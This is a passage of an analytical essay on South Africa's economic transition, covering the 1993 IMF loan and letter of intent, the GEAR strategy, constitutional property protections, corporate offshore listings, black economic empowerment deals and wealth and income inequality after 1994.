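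The staff instead used the Compensatory and Contingency Financing Facility. It lent quickly and with few conditions to countries that had temporarily lost export income or had to import unusually large amounts of grain. South Africa had suffered a severe drought and a fall in the price of gold. The IMF's *Compensatory Financing Purchases, January 1993*, a table of these loans, puts South Africa's combined shortfall at 803 million SDRs, the Fund's unit of account. The country borrowed 614 million SDRs, or about $850 million. This was 45 percent of its quota, the subscription that determines how much a member can borrow.

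Bond finds the official purpose suspicious because the drought had ended 18 months before. But the facility compensated countries for past losses, and its rules required approval within six months of the end of the shortfall, which the staff placed in the middle of 1993. The application therefore had to be approved by the end of that year, which explains why the loan came so soon before the election. The government needed the money for its reserves, and Bond is right that it did not need it to buy grain.

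When an IMF team came to Pretoria in April 1993, the ANC opposed any borrowing before a democratic election. It softened its position after the parties agreed in July on an election for the following April. In September Mandela and Michel Camdessus, the Fund's managing director, agreed over breakfast in Washington that the loan should go through quickly. An IMF team finished drafting the policy statement in South Africa in October.

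In the statement and its covering letter, usually called the letter of intent, the South African side warned against real wage increases, stressed controlling inflation, supported freer trade and repeatedly preferred market forces to regulation. It also promised to cut the budget deficit to 6 percent of GDP within a few years. The signatories were the finance minister, Derek Keys; Dawie de Villiers for the National Party; and Pravin Gordhan of the Natal Indian Congress, an ally of the ANC. The Transitional Executive Council approved the statement as the first item at its first meeting, on 7 December, and the IMF's board approved the loan on 22 December.

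Voters knew nothing of the letter until someone leaked it to the newspaper Business Day in March 1994, a month before the election. The critics' complaint about secrecy is well founded. Mandela had said in 1990 that negotiations could not take place behind the people's backs, yet an unelected council had made commitments on wages, budgets and trade without telling them.

The ANC's economists knew about the letter, however. On 5 November 1993 Manuel asked MERG to comment on the draft. John Sender, one of its economists, replied that the numbers mattered less than the "theoretical straightjacket" into which Keys and the IMF wanted to lock the next government. He deleted the phrases he thought most harmful and suggested that Manuel approach the Clinton administration directly. None of his changes appeared in the final version, and it is not clear whether the ANC put them to the Fund.

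### South Africa did draw the money

Padayachee later went through Treasury and IMF records with Ben Fine, the economist behind the minerals-energy complex thesis. Both are on the left and had long criticised the IMF, but they concluded that the loan was at most symbolic and did not cause the ANC's change of policy.

Padayachee and Fine also concluded that South Africa never drew the IMF loan. Their main evidence is an email from a long-serving Treasury official, who could not remember the Treasury ever drawing on an IMF facility. A former South African representative at the Fund thought the country might have drawn the loan but was not certain. Yet their table of transactions shows South Africa repaying it in 1997 and 1998, though they suggest that in a sense the country never repaid the money because it never took it.

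The IMF's records contradict them. Its table of purchases, the IMF's term for such drawings, shows that South Africa drew 614.43 million SDRs on 28 December 1993, six days after the board's approval. The IMF's 1998 annual report shows that South Africa repaid 307 million SDRs, half the loan, in the year to April 1998. The Treasury official may not have known about a 1993 transaction meant to support the central bank's reserves.

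Padayachee and Fine also took what looks like a normal repayment schedule, with repayments in 1997 and 1998, for a delay that the Fund had quietly overlooked, because they believed the loan was due within 30 days. Ordinary IMF loans ran for up to five years, which in this case meant until the end of 1998. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Africa Repays IMF on Time*, the country had also repaid its 1982 loan on time, in eight instalments over two years.

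The mistake matters for one of their arguments. In his 2013 review, Padayachee reasoned that because South Africa had not drawn the loan, the loan could only have been a stamp of approval for a policy already agreed in secret. But the country was short of reserves and used the money. Padayachee and Fine also doubt that it needed the loan, because the Fund's staff expected exports and other foreign earnings to exceed payments for imports in 1993. South Africa was losing reserves despite this surplus, because investors were taking out more money than the surplus brought in.

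But the IMF's payment to South Africa does not support the view that the Fund captured the new government. Under a stand-by arrangement, the Fund pays in instalments and can stop if the borrower breaks its promises. South Africa instead received the whole sum in one payment four months before the election, so the Fund had no later instalments to withhold.

### Whether the letter bound the new government

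Terreblanche argues that the letter committed the council to neoliberalism and market fundamentalism. Bond also sees the Fund's influence in appointments. He reports that Camdessus put intense pressure on the council to keep Keys as finance minister and Chris Stals as governor of the Reserve Bank, and Mandela's government did keep both. Padayachee and Fine answer that an authoritative but anonymous source told them Mandela had said as early as 1991 that he wanted to keep Stals. Readers cannot check this, and Mandela could have both wanted to keep Stals and been under pressure to do so.

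"We did not sell out!" Mboweni said in a 2004 speech. He said that the loan carried no conditions and that the ANC only had to assure the Fund that a future government would follow prudent policies, which it had already decided to do in *Ready to Govern*. As one of the officials involved, he had a strong interest in saying so, but he is right that the ANC's decision came before the assurance.

He is less accurate about the conditions. The facility did not normally require specific policies. But according to the IMF's history, the Fund's staff and management were so uncertain about future policy that they interpreted the rules strictly. They required a memorandum on the policies South Africa would follow in 1994, and they wanted both the finance minister and representatives of the Transitional Executive Council to sign the letter. The Fund was plainly trying to commit the ANC and its allies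 before they took office.

Padayachee and Fine also think there were few or no conditions, but one of their reasons is wrong. They say that South Africa was drawing on its own reserves at the Fund, which members can do freely. But by their own figures, these reserves were less than 0.1 percent of the loan. South Africa was borrowing, on terms stricter than usual for the facility but much lighter than those of a stand-by arrangement.

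Even Sender, who disliked the letter, thought the numbers left plenty of room, because the drafters had hedged them with words such as "aim" and "projected". He thought the more serious risk was that the ANC would accept the theory behind them. Padayachee and Fine concede that ANC negotiators may have been told, and wrongly believed, that the loan carried strict conditions. If so, the letter could have changed policy without being legally binding.

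The new government's later behaviour suggests that it did not feel bound to the Fund. Camdessus sent one deputy to South Africa in February 1995 and another that December to discuss further lending, but neither made progress. In October 1996, when reserves covered only a few weeks of imports, he offered Mandela a multibillion-dollar loan on conditions much like the policies the government was already following. Mandela agreed in principle and praised the Fund to the press. That evening Manuel, by then finance minister, told Camdessus that the ANC had vetoed the loan.

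### GEAR and its results

GEAR is the clearest evidence of how far policy had moved. It set targets of 6 percent annual growth and 400,000 new jobs a year by 2000. It called for cutting the budget deficit to 3 percent of GDP, reducing tariffs, relaxing exchange controls, selling some state assets and holding down wage increases. Manuel told the ANC's allies in the unions and the Communist Party that its main elements were not negotiable.

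Terreblanche is right that GEAR resembles the 1993 letter in calling for low inflation, wage restraint, freer trade and smaller deficits. But GEAR's deficit target of 3 percent is much harder to meet than the letter's 6 percent. If the letter was an embryo of GEAR, as he says, the government added a good deal to it, though no loan required it to.

A simpler explanation is that Manuel published GEAR in June 1996 because he badly needed investors to trust him. The rand had come under attack in February, at first because of false rumours about Mandela's health, and by October it had lost 20 percent of its value against the dollar. Mandela moved Manuel to the finance ministry at the end of March. When a reporter asked Manuel that month what the markets wanted to know about exchange controls, he snapped, "What is this market?" Investors became even more doubtful about him.

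The currency crisis cannot be the whole explanation, because the government's policies had been cautious from the beginning. The IMF (1997) credited the "cautious stance" of the new administration's policies with helping economic performance after the 1994 election. The crisis probably made ministers go further and faster in a direction they had already chosen.

There is little sign that the IMF wrote the strategy, although two World Bank economists worked on it with South African officials and academics. In the late summer of 1996, some IMF staff still wanted tighter monetary policy and deeper reforms as conditions for any new loan. Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, overruled them. He had already told Manuel that the strategy was excellent, and he wanted the IMF to support the government's own programme.

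Nicoli Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, described GEAR at the time as a gamble on investment, because its forecasts depended on private companies responding strongly to the government's good behaviour. Foreign lenders did respond, and IMF figures show net international reserves rising from $1.3 billion at the end of 1996 to $4.4 billion in April 1998 as foreigners bought South African bonds and shares. The government also met its deficit target.

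The government's gamble on growth and jobs failed. The South African Reserve Bank reported weak growth in 1998 and formal employment at its lowest level in nearly twenty years. The financial crisis that began in Asia in 1997 explains some of this. Even so, the government had done most of what investors were supposed to want, and the jobs it had forecast did not appear.

### Four explanations of the turn

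Of the proposed explanations, a private bargain has the least evidence behind it. The known contacts are consistent with a bargain, but also with ordinary lobbying. A bargain is most plausible as an explanation for the changes of 1992, which followed two years in which Mandela and Oppenheimer reportedly met regularly. It adds little to an explanation of 1996, when a currency crisis gave ministers enough reason to worry about investors, even without an earlier promise.

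Outside pressure was real, though the IMF had little formal power. In both 1993 and 1996 South Africa was losing reserves because people were moving money out of the country, and any government would have had to respond. Adam Habib, a South African political scientist, argues that the ANC made its economic choices because investors and large companies had more leverage over the new leaders than unions or poor voters did. His explanation belongs to the structural version of the critique and does not depend on what anyone said at Brenthurst. It explains the direction of policy better than the timing, because investors had been leaving since the 1980s, yet the ANC kept to growth through redistribution until 1992.

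There is better evidence that local business leaders and officials persuaded the ANC to change its economic policy. As finance minister, Keys set up an Economic Technical Committee that brought the parties together. Patti Waldmeir, a journalist who covered the transition, writes that this committee was central in persuading them to apply for the IMF loan. She also writes that de Klerk's government could hardly believe its luck as the ANC's economic views changed, and that Keys made sure his colleagues did not gloat. Padayachee and Fine doubt that it was mostly luck, because the government had worked towards this result since the early 1990s. They give more weight to local business, the outgoing state and some senior ANC economists than to the IMF or the World Bank.

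Keys had run Gencor, one of the large mining houses, before he joined the cabinet, and as a minister he helped shape the ANC's economic views. Terreblanche therefore has a point about the mining industry's influence, even if the secret meetings never took place as he describes them. But the ANC's leaders could have rejected Keys's advice, and some of their own economists urged them to.

ANC leaders may have accepted fiscal restraint because they thought it was right. In October 1993, IMF staff calculated that raising social spending on everyone to the level whites enjoyed would take an extra 11 percent of GDP, which they called impossible to finance. That figure could alarm ANC leaders without any bribe or threat. Alan Hirsch, an economist who worked for the new government, argues in *Season of Hope* (2005) that they kept deficits low partly because they feared falling into debt and losing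 control of policy to the IMF. According to the IMF's history, Manuel strongly believed in fiscal discipline.

The constraints still left room for choice. When the IMF's board discussed the loan, Canada's representative argued that South Africa could not ignore its social backlogs, and suggested lower interest rates and a weaker rand in return for a temporary freeze on wages and prices. The American representative partly supported him, but most of the board did not. Since even members of the IMF's board disagreed about how tight policy had to be, ANC leaders who said there was no alternative were making a judgement and could have made a different one.

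This judgement is hard to distinguish from persuasion, because people who have been persuaded hold the view as their own. In October 1996, ANC leaders overruled Mandela and turned down the IMF's money, but kept the economic policies it was meant to support. This is slight evidence of their own judgement, since people who had adopted those policies only to satisfy the Fund would have had good reason to take the loan. The secret-bargain version of Terreblanche's first premise remains unproven, and his second premise is weaker still, because the ANC's leaders kept to the policy when nobody could hold them to a promise.

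## How existing owners were protected and new ones brought in

The negotiators wrote three protections for the old order into the 1993 interim constitution: a right to property, an independent central bank, and guarantees of civil servants' jobs and pensions. Large shareholders gained most after the election, when the ANC government relaxed exchange controls and let five big companies move their main stock-exchange listings to London.

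Bond includes most of these measures in a list of twelve "devils" in The Conversation, and concludes that ANC leaders made a pact with Afrikaner nationalists and big business. The list is a good guide to the critics' objections, but it mixes terms the parties bargained over with debts the new government inherited and policies it chose years later. Some entries also need correcting.

### Property, the central bank and civil servants

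The interim constitution gave everyone the right to acquire and hold rights in property. Section 25 of the final constitution instead forbids the state to take property arbitrarily. The state may expropriate in the public interest, which includes land reform, if it pays compensation that is "just and equitable". Market value is only one factor. A court must also consider how the owner acquired the property, what it is used for and how much the state has invested in it. People who lost land through racial laws after 19 June 1913, the date of the Native Land Act, can claim it back or seek other redress. The government later chose to buy farms only from willing sellers at market prices, although the constitution did not require this.

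Sibanda and Raboshakga (2023), in *A question of underlying interests*, argue that the most important concession was separating land from every other kind of property. The National Party could tell its voters that existing property was safe, and the ANC could tell its voters that land reform had a constitutional basis. But the constitution makes no specific commitment to redistribute shares, factories or bank deposits. This suited companies better than farmers in an economy where most large fortunes were no longer in land.

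Sibanda and Raboshakga argue that business worked hard to secure its position and got much of its "wish list", but they do not try to establish whether there was a secret deal. Both claims are true, but they are weak evidence that business had influence, because most democratic constitutions protect property and the ANC might well have accepted a property clause without any pressure from business.

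The property clause has also protected owners less than its critics suggest. A 2002 law placed all mineral rights in the custody of the state, and mining companies had to apply to convert their old rights into new ones. In a 2013 test case, the Constitutional Court ruled that the state had become the custodian of these rights rather than their owner, so it had not expropriated them and owed no compensation.

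The parties bargained over the property clause in 1993, and an elected assembly kept a version of it in 1996 as section 25 of the constitution. Parliament can amend the section with the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. The ANC had that much support on its own between 2004 and 2009 but did not change the section. In December 2021 it tried to provide explicitly for expropriation without compensation, but won 204 votes when it needed 267. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Expropriation Act, an ordinary law that allows the state to pay nothing in limited cases, such as abandoned land, where a court would consider that just.

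Reserve Bank independence was harder to remove, because it was one of the 34 binding principles of 1993. The bank must protect the value of the currency "in the interest of balanced and sustainable economic growth" and act independently while regularly consulting the finance minister. Business had lobbied for this. According to Sibanda and Raboshakga, a panel of economists sponsored by the banking group Nedcor and Old Mutual supported it. Bond thinks they wanted to shield the bank from pressure for more government spending.

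An independent central bank protects people who hold money and bonds, including pensioners, from inflation, while people in debt pay more when interest rates rise. Bond blames the bank's independence for high interest rates, and the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, did reach 25.5 percent in August 1998 (Gqubule 2021, *Black Economic Empowerment Transactions in South Africa after 1994*). Bond also blames it for the relaxation of exchange controls, but the finance minister decides that policy. Since 2000 the government has also set the bank's inflation target, so the bank chooses only how to meet it.

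The sunset clauses mostly protected white officials, police and soldiers, who could have obstructed the new government or, in the soldiers' case, overthrown it. The interim constitution kept civil servants in their posts, safeguarded their pension terms and provided for a power-sharing cabinet. Mining houses and insurers gained only indirectly, from a quieter transition. The ANC openly offered these concessions and its executive debated them, so they are the clearest case of a bargain in the settlement. The concessions were temporary, except for the pensions.

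### Debts, tariffs and taxes

Bond's list begins with the repayment of apartheid-era foreign debt. He puts the debt at $25 billion and says repaying it denied Mandela money for basic needs. But Gqubule cites Treasury figures that put the government's foreign debt in 1996 at only 1.9 percent of GDP, or roughly $3 billion. Most of the $25 billion must therefore have been owed by companies, banks and state corporations such as the electricity utility, Eskom. Their repayments used up scarce foreign currency, but refusing to pay would not have given the government another $25 billion to spend on houses and clinics.

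The government's domestic debt put far more strain on the budget, since its total debt was 49.5 percent of GDP. Campaigners called the apartheid debt odious, meaning that an illegitimate regime had borrowed the money to oppress people who should not now have to repay it. The argument has moral force, but many of the creditors were pension funds, including those of the civil service, and a default would have hurt black nurses and teachers as well as white officials. The new government chose to honour the debt it inherited. For the foreign part, it also inherited the old government's September 1993 agreement with foreign banks on how to repay about $5 billion frozen in 1985.

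Bond objects that South Africa joined the World Trade Organization as a "transitional" rather than a developing economy, which he says destroyed many clothing, textile and appliance firms. The outgoing government had made the tariff offer before the election. The new government accepted it, then cut some tariffs, including those on clothing, faster than the agreement required.

Tariff cuts don't fit easily on a list of favours to existing owners, because they exposed the existing owners of textile mills and appliance factories to foreign competition. Moeletsi Mbeki's explanation is that the "oligarchs" wanted protection for themselves while manufacturers of consumer goods faced that competition. But the largest groups had bought heavily into manufacturing. According to Gqubule, Anglo American controlled five of the country's ten largest industrial companies by the end of the 1970s. Some of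 the oligarchs' own factories therefore stood to lose from cheaper imports. Manufacturing fell from 20.9 percent of GDP in 1994 to 13.2 percent in 2019, although tariff cuts were only one of the causes.

The old government also began the company tax cuts that Bond complains about. It lowered the main rate from 48 to 40 percent in 1993, and elected governments later lowered it to 29 percent.

### How large companies moved abroad

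The new government began to relax exchange controls in March 1995, when it abolished the financial rand, a separate, cheaper currency for foreign investors that had discouraged them from pulling out. It then loosened the rules for residents in stages. In February 2001, for instance, it raised the amount of South African money a company could put into an approved foreign investment from R50 million to R500 million. The new rules helped anyone wealthy enough to want money abroad, and made it easier for companies to threaten to invest elsewhere, which was useful to them even if they stayed.

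At about the same time, the two largest insurers stopped being mutuals, which are companies owned by their policyholders. Sanlam converted in 1998 and Old Mutual in 1999, and both gave their policyholders shares. The two had controlled about a fifth of the stock market in 1994. Bond calls the conversions a privatisation of "historic mutual wealth". That is partly fair, because generations of savers had built up the reserves and only people who held policies at the time received shares. But the policyholders were already the legal owners, so the state gave away none of its own assets. The insurers sought the conversions and the government approved them. There is no sign that anyone raised the matter in the talks of 1990 to 1994.

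Old Mutual then moved its main listing to London, as four other companies did. Bond writes that the government let most of the ten biggest companies leave in the late 1990s. Walters and Prinsloo (2002), in *The impact of offshore listings on the South African economy*, count four such moves by the end of 1999 and five by the end of 2000. Billiton, which had bought Gencor's interests outside gold and platinum, moved first, in July 1997. South African Breweries, Anglo American and Old Mutual followed in 1999, and Dimension Data, a computer-network company, in 2000.

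A company that moved its main listing became legally foreign, with its head office in London. There it could raise money more cheaply and buy businesses around the world. Its mines and breweries could not be moved, and the government allowed the new listing only on condition that the South African assets stay in the country, where they remained subject to South African tax, labour and mining law. The move mainly protected future growth, since a South African government would have no authority over businesses the company later bought abroad.

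The move also changed who the owners were. Foreign ownership of Anglo American rose from 16.9 percent at the end of 1998 to 77.5 percent at the end of 2001, partly because Anglo had merged with its foreign affiliate, Minorco. At South African Breweries, it rose from 19.7 to 59.8 percent over the same period. South African shareholders who sold their shares received cash, while those who kept them owned part of a British firm that depended less and less on South Africa. Economic continuity in this case meant that owners kept their wealth, though not always in the same companies.

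Critics said at the time that the listings would drain money from the country. The Mail & Guardian reported that some economists thought dividends paid to the new head offices were undermining growth and job creation. Walters and Prinsloo found that the five companies' net dividend outflow rose from R1.9 billion in 1999 to R4.9 billion in 2000 and R7.1 billion in 2001. They estimated that national income in 2000 would have been about half a percent higher without the outflow. They found no noticeable effect on output growth, because the companies had closed none of their South African operations.

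They published this in the Reserve Bank's bulletin, and the bank administered the exchange controls, so they had some reason to favour the decision. But their figures also support a better argument for the critics than the one about growth. To get permission, a company was supposed to match the dividends it sent to London with the dividends it paid to its South African shareholders, so that the country lost no foreign currency. In 2000 the five companies together sent out R9.8 billion and paid back R5 billion. Either the government did not enforce its condition or the condition could not work once foreigners had bought so many of the shares.

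The consultancy BusinessMap was more hopeful, finding that dividends from abroad and export earnings were growing faster than the outflow, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Inflows offset SA dual-listing impact* (2002). In 2001 the five companies accounted for only about a third of the gap between the dividends South Africa paid to foreigners and those it received. The listings did contribute to the deficits, but Bond's claim that they caused "permanent balance of payments deficits" goes too far.

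Terreblanche and Moeletsi Mbeki both count permission to leave among the things business got from its deal with the ANC. The government granted it between three and six years after the election, when ministers were trying to attract foreign investors and had already begun to relax exchange controls. The decision could be explained by an old promise to business or by the government's policy at the time. The government could have refused. Of the measures on Bond's list, this one shows most clearly that the elected government helped to put private wealth out of its own reach.

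### The first empowerment deals

Black economic empowerment began before the ANC took office. According to Levy and colleagues, the old government sold its sorghum-beer industry to black entrepreneurs in 1990. On 13 May 1993 Sanlam announced the sale of 10 percent of the insurer Metropolitan Life, for R137 million, to a consortium led by Nthato Motlana, a Soweto businessman and the Mandela family's doctor. A state lender, the Industrial Development Corporation, financed the purchase. The consortium soon took the name New Africa Investments Limited, or Nail.

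Gqubule puts the stake that Sanlam sold in Metropolitan Life at 10 percent, while Levy and colleagues put it at 16 percent. Moeletsi Mbeki says that the buyers got control of the company through a small package of shares with extra votes, and that the company itself had to repay their loan. If he is right about the loan, the buyers risked very little.

Anglo American's deals were larger. In February 1995 it announced it would split Johannesburg Consolidated Investments (JCI), a mining house it controlled, into three. It kept the platinum business, which Gqubule calls the "crown jewels", and offered black investors about 35 percent of each of the other two parts. In November 1996 a group led by Cyril Ramaphosa, the ANC's former chief constitutional negotiator, paid R2.6 billion for its share of Johnnic, the part with interests in beer, cars, food and newspapers. In February 1997 a consortium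 led by Mzi Khumalo, a former political prisoner on Robben Island, paid R2.9 billion for 34.9 percent of what remained of JCI.

Khumalo's consortium had to outbid Nail and paid 12 percent more than the market price in cash, so Anglo gave nothing away in that sale. The buyers also took on the risk that the gold price would fall. Khumalo's own group could not raise the money it had promised, and its stake in the consortium shrank to 11 percent. Levy and colleagues say the Johnnic shares, by contrast, were sold at a discount, which would have been a real but modest transfer of wealth.

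### Buying shares on credit

Apartheid had left few black South Africans with any capital, so nearly all the early buyers borrowed. World Socialist Web Site (1999), a hostile but clear source on this point, describes the usual method. A bank set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that existed only to carry out the deal and lasted three to five years. The shares it bought served as security for the loan. The plan worked only if share prices kept rising and interest rates stayed moderate.

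Suppose a consortium buys R100 million of shares entirely on credit, at 15 percent interest a year, and the shares pay no dividends. After three years it owes R100 million × 1.15³, or about R152 million. If the shares have risen 10 percent a year, they are worth R100 million × 1.10³, or about R133 million. Although the shares have gained a third in value, the buyers have no equity and the lender is R19 million short.

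The shares would have to rise by more than 15 percent a year for the buyers to end up with anything. At 20 percent a year the shares would be worth R173 million, leaving the buyers with R21 million. If the seller had discounted the same shares to R80 million, the debt would have grown to R122 million, and the buyers would have kept about R11 million even at 10 percent annual growth.

In 1998 share prices fell as interest rates rose. Segal and Brown (1998), in *Market blues for black groups*, reported that the value of 28 black-controlled companies had fallen from R67.8 billion to R48.3 billion, and that high interest rates threatened their ability to repay their loans. According to Levy and colleagues, black ownership on the stock exchange fell from 8 percent to less than 4 percent. Van Wyk quotes a much higher peak of almost 20 percent in 1998, which is hard to believe. The market was worth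 about R1,130 billion at the end of 1997, so the 28 companies at their peak made up about 6 percent of it, and outside shareholders owned part of those companies.

Nail survived the crash but broke up in 1999. *Black economic empowerment*, from the Helen Suzman Foundation, a liberal think tank, blames the breakup on an attempt by Nail's directors to enrich themselves, which led to a shareholders' revolt and Motlana's resignation.

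The sellers had already been paid, and the banks had earned fees and interest, although a bank could lose money when the shares no longer covered its loan. This kind of financing remained common. The Los Angeles Times (2008) described the same use of shares as collateral during the next big market fall. Pengelly's *Stung by BEE* reported that empowerment lending had been very profitable for the banks, but many deals were by then "underwater", with debts larger than the value of the shares.

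Patrice Motsepe, a mining lawyer, did much better with a different kind of deal. In 1997 the gold price was falling and AngloGold wanted to sell some poorly performing mines. According to Levy and colleagues, Motsepe could not get a bank loan of about $8 million, so AngloGold let him pay out of the mines' future profits. He restructured the mines and paid the full price within three years. Because he ran the business himself and paid for it from its earnings, he did not need the stock market to rise. Few early buyers had either his experience or that much control over what they had bought.

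### From private deals to law

The losses of 1998 persuaded many black business people that private deals were not enough. That year the Black Management Forum, an association of black managers, pressed for a commission on empowerment, which Ramaphosa chaired. Levy and colleagues say the government set up the commission, while van Wyk says the Black Business Council, which represented eleven black business organisations, appointed it. The commission wanted the state to drive empowerment rather than leave it to companies.

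The government started with mining, where a 2002 law required companies converting their old mineral rights to meet empowerment conditions. A draft charter leaked that year proposed 51 percent black ownership within ten years, and foreign investors sold South African assets. According to the South African Reserve Bank's *Quarterly Economic Review* (2002), strong inflows into shares and bonds in the second quarter turned into outflows of almost the same size in the third, and market participants linked the reversal to the leak. The government settled on 26 percent black ownership.

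The government and the mining companies argued for years about which shares counted towards the 26 percent target for black ownership. The companies wanted to keep counting shares that black shareholders had sold to white or foreign buyers, because otherwise they would have to find new black partners and perhaps offer another discount. But if those shares counted, black ownership could disappear while every company still complied. A revised charter raised the target to 30 percent in 2018, and the dispute continued.

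The Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act of 2003 extended the policy to the rest of the economy and beyond share ownership. Companies earn points for black ownership and management, training, buying from and supporting smaller black-owned firms, and social spending. The act does not force private companies to sell shares, but a company with a low score loses access to government contracts. Government suppliers improve their own scores by buying from firms that score well, so companies that never deal with the state also have a reason to raise their scores.

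Ownership proved easier to change than management. Levy and colleagues report that by 2014 the four large construction companies they examined had all met their industry's target for black ownership, and two were more than 45 percent black-owned. All four were well short of their targets for black managers.

Parliament amended the act in 2013 and made it a crime to pass off a white-run business as black-owned, a practice known as fronting. The amended act was still the main empowerment law in 2025, when the government changed or tried to change several policies around it. From January the labour minister could set racial targets, industry by industry, for the workforces of employers with at least 50 workers. In March the trade minister proposed a fund that would collect R20 billion a year for five years, largely from companies, to finance black-owned businesses. In May the communications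 minister proposed letting foreign telecommunications companies invest in local skills and suppliers instead of selling 30 percent of their shares to black partners. Both proposals would have moved empowerment policy away from the share deals with which it began.

### Did white business design empowerment?

Moeletsi Mbeki says that South Africa did trade political power for economic continuity, and that black leaders had to leave the business environment as they found it in return for their shares. In an interview with Nieuwoudt (2009), *South Africa's Black Economic Empowerment Has Failed*, he adds that the policy "strikes a fatal blow against the emergence of black entrepreneurship" because people who are given shares have no need to build companies.

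The early deals partly support him. Sanlam sold the Metropolitan Life stake a year before the ANC could have forced it to, and its own executives worked out the terms. Van Wyk writes that large companies broke themselves up voluntarily because they feared the state would otherwise do it. As early as 1986, according to Sibanda and Raboshakga, Gavin Relly of Anglo American predicted that "the complexion of South African business" would be transformed in many respects but that private ownership would have to remain. Relly does not mention buying anyone off, but he clearly saw that black participation and secure property could go together.

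Anglo had also done something similar in 1964, when, according to Gqubule, it helped Afrikaner investors take over the mining house Genmin. Afrikaner nationalists had by then been in power for 16 years. Fine and Rustomjee saw the deal as English-speaking capital consciously accommodating Afrikaner capital. Having made peace with one set of new rulers this way, Anglo might well have thought of doing so again.

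But the idea of black ownership did not come from white business. In 1990 the black chamber of commerce, Nafcoc, was already asking for 40 percent of the shares in listed companies by 2000. The ANC's 1994 election platform made completely ending white domination of business ownership a "central objective". The state lent the money for the first big deal, and black groups competed with each other to buy JCI. Supporters of black ownership had their own reasons for wanting it, and many thought a democracy in which whites still owned nearly everything would not last. White business had its greatest influence on the form of the early deals, in which black investors used borrowed money to buy small stakes at or near the market price.

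Mbeki's claim fits the later laws much less well. A company that wanted political peace while conceding as little as possible would not have designed the mining charter. Large firms did weaken the rules. Gqubule, who supports empowerment, accuses mining and financial companies of bullying the government into fatal compromises, but he is describing resistance to a policy that others had written.

By then the ANC had its own interests in empowerment. Levy and colleagues report that in 2004 a group led by a former senior telecommunications official and dominated by allies of President Thabo Mbeki acquired a large stake in Telkom, the state-controlled telephone company, with subsidised support from a state investment fund. In the same year Eskom awarded a contract for power-station boilers to a joint venture between Hitachi and Chancellor House, the ANC's investment arm. In deals like these,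 politicians were helping their own party and its friends, and white business had no need to bribe them.

Chatterjee, Valodia and Siwisa (2025), in *Empowerment versus (re)distribution in South Africa*, put less weight on who thought of empowerment and compare its course after 1994 with the earlier rise of Afrikaner business. Afrikaner investors gained real control over mines while their own party ran the state. Much of their money came through Sanlam, then still a mutual, so some of the gains went to ordinary white savers. The black buyers of the 1990s had debts and minority stakes, and Sanlam was becoming a company run for its shareholders. On this view, even a sincere offer from white business would have done little for most black South Africans if it took the same form.

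## What happened to wealth, income and land after 1994

Wealth in South Africa is about as concentrated now as it was at the end of apartheid. But the richest people are no longer almost all white, and most of the conglomerates that dominated the economy in 1990 have broken up or moved abroad. Critics of the settlement often treat these three things as one, although each can change without the others. The richest tenth could own the same share of wealth even if black millionaires made up half of it, and a white family could keep its fortune after selling all its shares in Anglo American.

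The critics' third premise is that the bargain kept existing owners in place. A steady concentration of wealth only partly supports this, because it does not show who the wealthy are.

### How concentrated wealth is

South Africa has no official register of what people own. *Wealth Inequality in South Africa, 1993-2017* (Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin, 2021) therefore estimates the distribution of wealth by combining household surveys going back to 1993, the Reserve Bank's totals for household assets and debts, and tax returns for 2010 to 2017, which covered roughly the top 30 percent of earners.

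Their main technique, income capitalisation, estimates assets from income. For example, they assigned one-thousandth of all the shares that households owned to a taxpayer who received one-thousandth of all dividends paid to households. They treated interest, rent and pension contributions in much the same way. They took the figures for owner-occupied homes and debts from the surveys, because these produce no income.

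By one estimate, the richest tenth of adults owned 86 percent of household wealth in 2017, and the richest 1 percent owned 55 percent. The richest 3,500 adults owned about 15 percent, slightly more than the poorest 90 percent (about 32 million adults) owned together. The poorer half of the population owed more than it owned. Almost all bonds and shares belonged to the top tenth.

The richest tenth of South Africans held between 80 and 90 percent of the country's wealth from 1993 to 2017, with no lasting trend. The World Inequality Report 2026 still puts their share at about 86 percent, according to The Herald's *SA’s top 10% hold 86% of wealth, report finds* (2025).

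The level of wealth inequality is more certain than the trend. The top tenth still owned about 80 percent of wealth when Chatterjee and colleagues assumed that official statistics missed half the value of housing, and again when they left out debts. In a survey that asked people what they owned, the top 0.1 percent held less than a tenth of all wealth, compared with nearly a third in the main estimate. But the people in that survey reported less than 4 percent of the bonds and shares that the Reserve Bank counts, so it is a poor guide to the very rich. The capitalisation method assumes that everyone earns the same return on a given type of asset, so it exaggerates the wealth of rich investors if they earn more than others.

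There were no tax records to use for the years before 2010, so Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much the tax data changed the survey results in 2010 to 2017 and applied the same correction to earlier years. If the surveys missed more or fewer of the rich in 1993 than they did later, the estimated trend is wrong. The estimated rise in the top 0.1 percent's share of wealth, from 22 to 31 percent, is therefore less certain than the finding that the top tenth has always owned most of the wealth.

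They also found that wealth was as unequal among people of the same age as in the whole population, so the rich are not simply older people who have had longer to save. They infer that inheritance matters a great deal. That would suggest continuity between the rich families of 1990 and those of today, but they did not follow families over time, and the tax records do not give taxpayers' race.

### Income and wealth by race

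Czajka and Gethin's working paper *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (2025), which has not been peer-reviewed, combines surveys with tax records, national accounts and government budgets from 1993 to 2019. They count Coloured and Asian people separately, so "black" in their figures means only people whom apartheid law classified as African.

The average white income was 15.7 times the average black income in 1993, about 17 times in the mid-2000s and 9.3 times in 2019. The table shows each group's share of total income before and after taxes and government spending.

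| Group, 1993 → 2019 | Population (%) | Income before taxes and transfers (%) | Net transfer (% of national income) | Income after taxes and transfers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.0 → 7.3 | 65.2 → 40.9 | −13.4 → −12.3 | 51.8 → 28.6 |
| Black, richest tenth | 7.6 → 8.2 | 12.5 → 30.5 | +0.4 → −6.5 | 12.9 → 24.0 |
| Black, other nine-tenths | 68.3 → 74.0 | 12.2 → 17.0 | +12.7 → +19.0 | 24.9 → 36.0 |
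| Coloured | 8.5 → 8.3 | 5.5 → 7.6 | +0.9 → +0.3 | 6.4 → 8.0 |
| Asian | 2.6 → 2.1 | 4.7 → 4.1 | −0.7 → −0.6 | 4.0 → 3.5 |

Source: Czajka and Gethin.

The white share of income fell by more than a third while the black share rose, but the white share of the population fell even faster. The average white income rose from about $45,000 a year to $62,000 after adjusting for prices, although the poorer half of whites gained very little.

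Black South Africans made up almost none of the top 1 percent of earners at the start of the 1990s. By 2019, they made up about a quarter of the top 1 percent and 44 percent of the top 10 percent.

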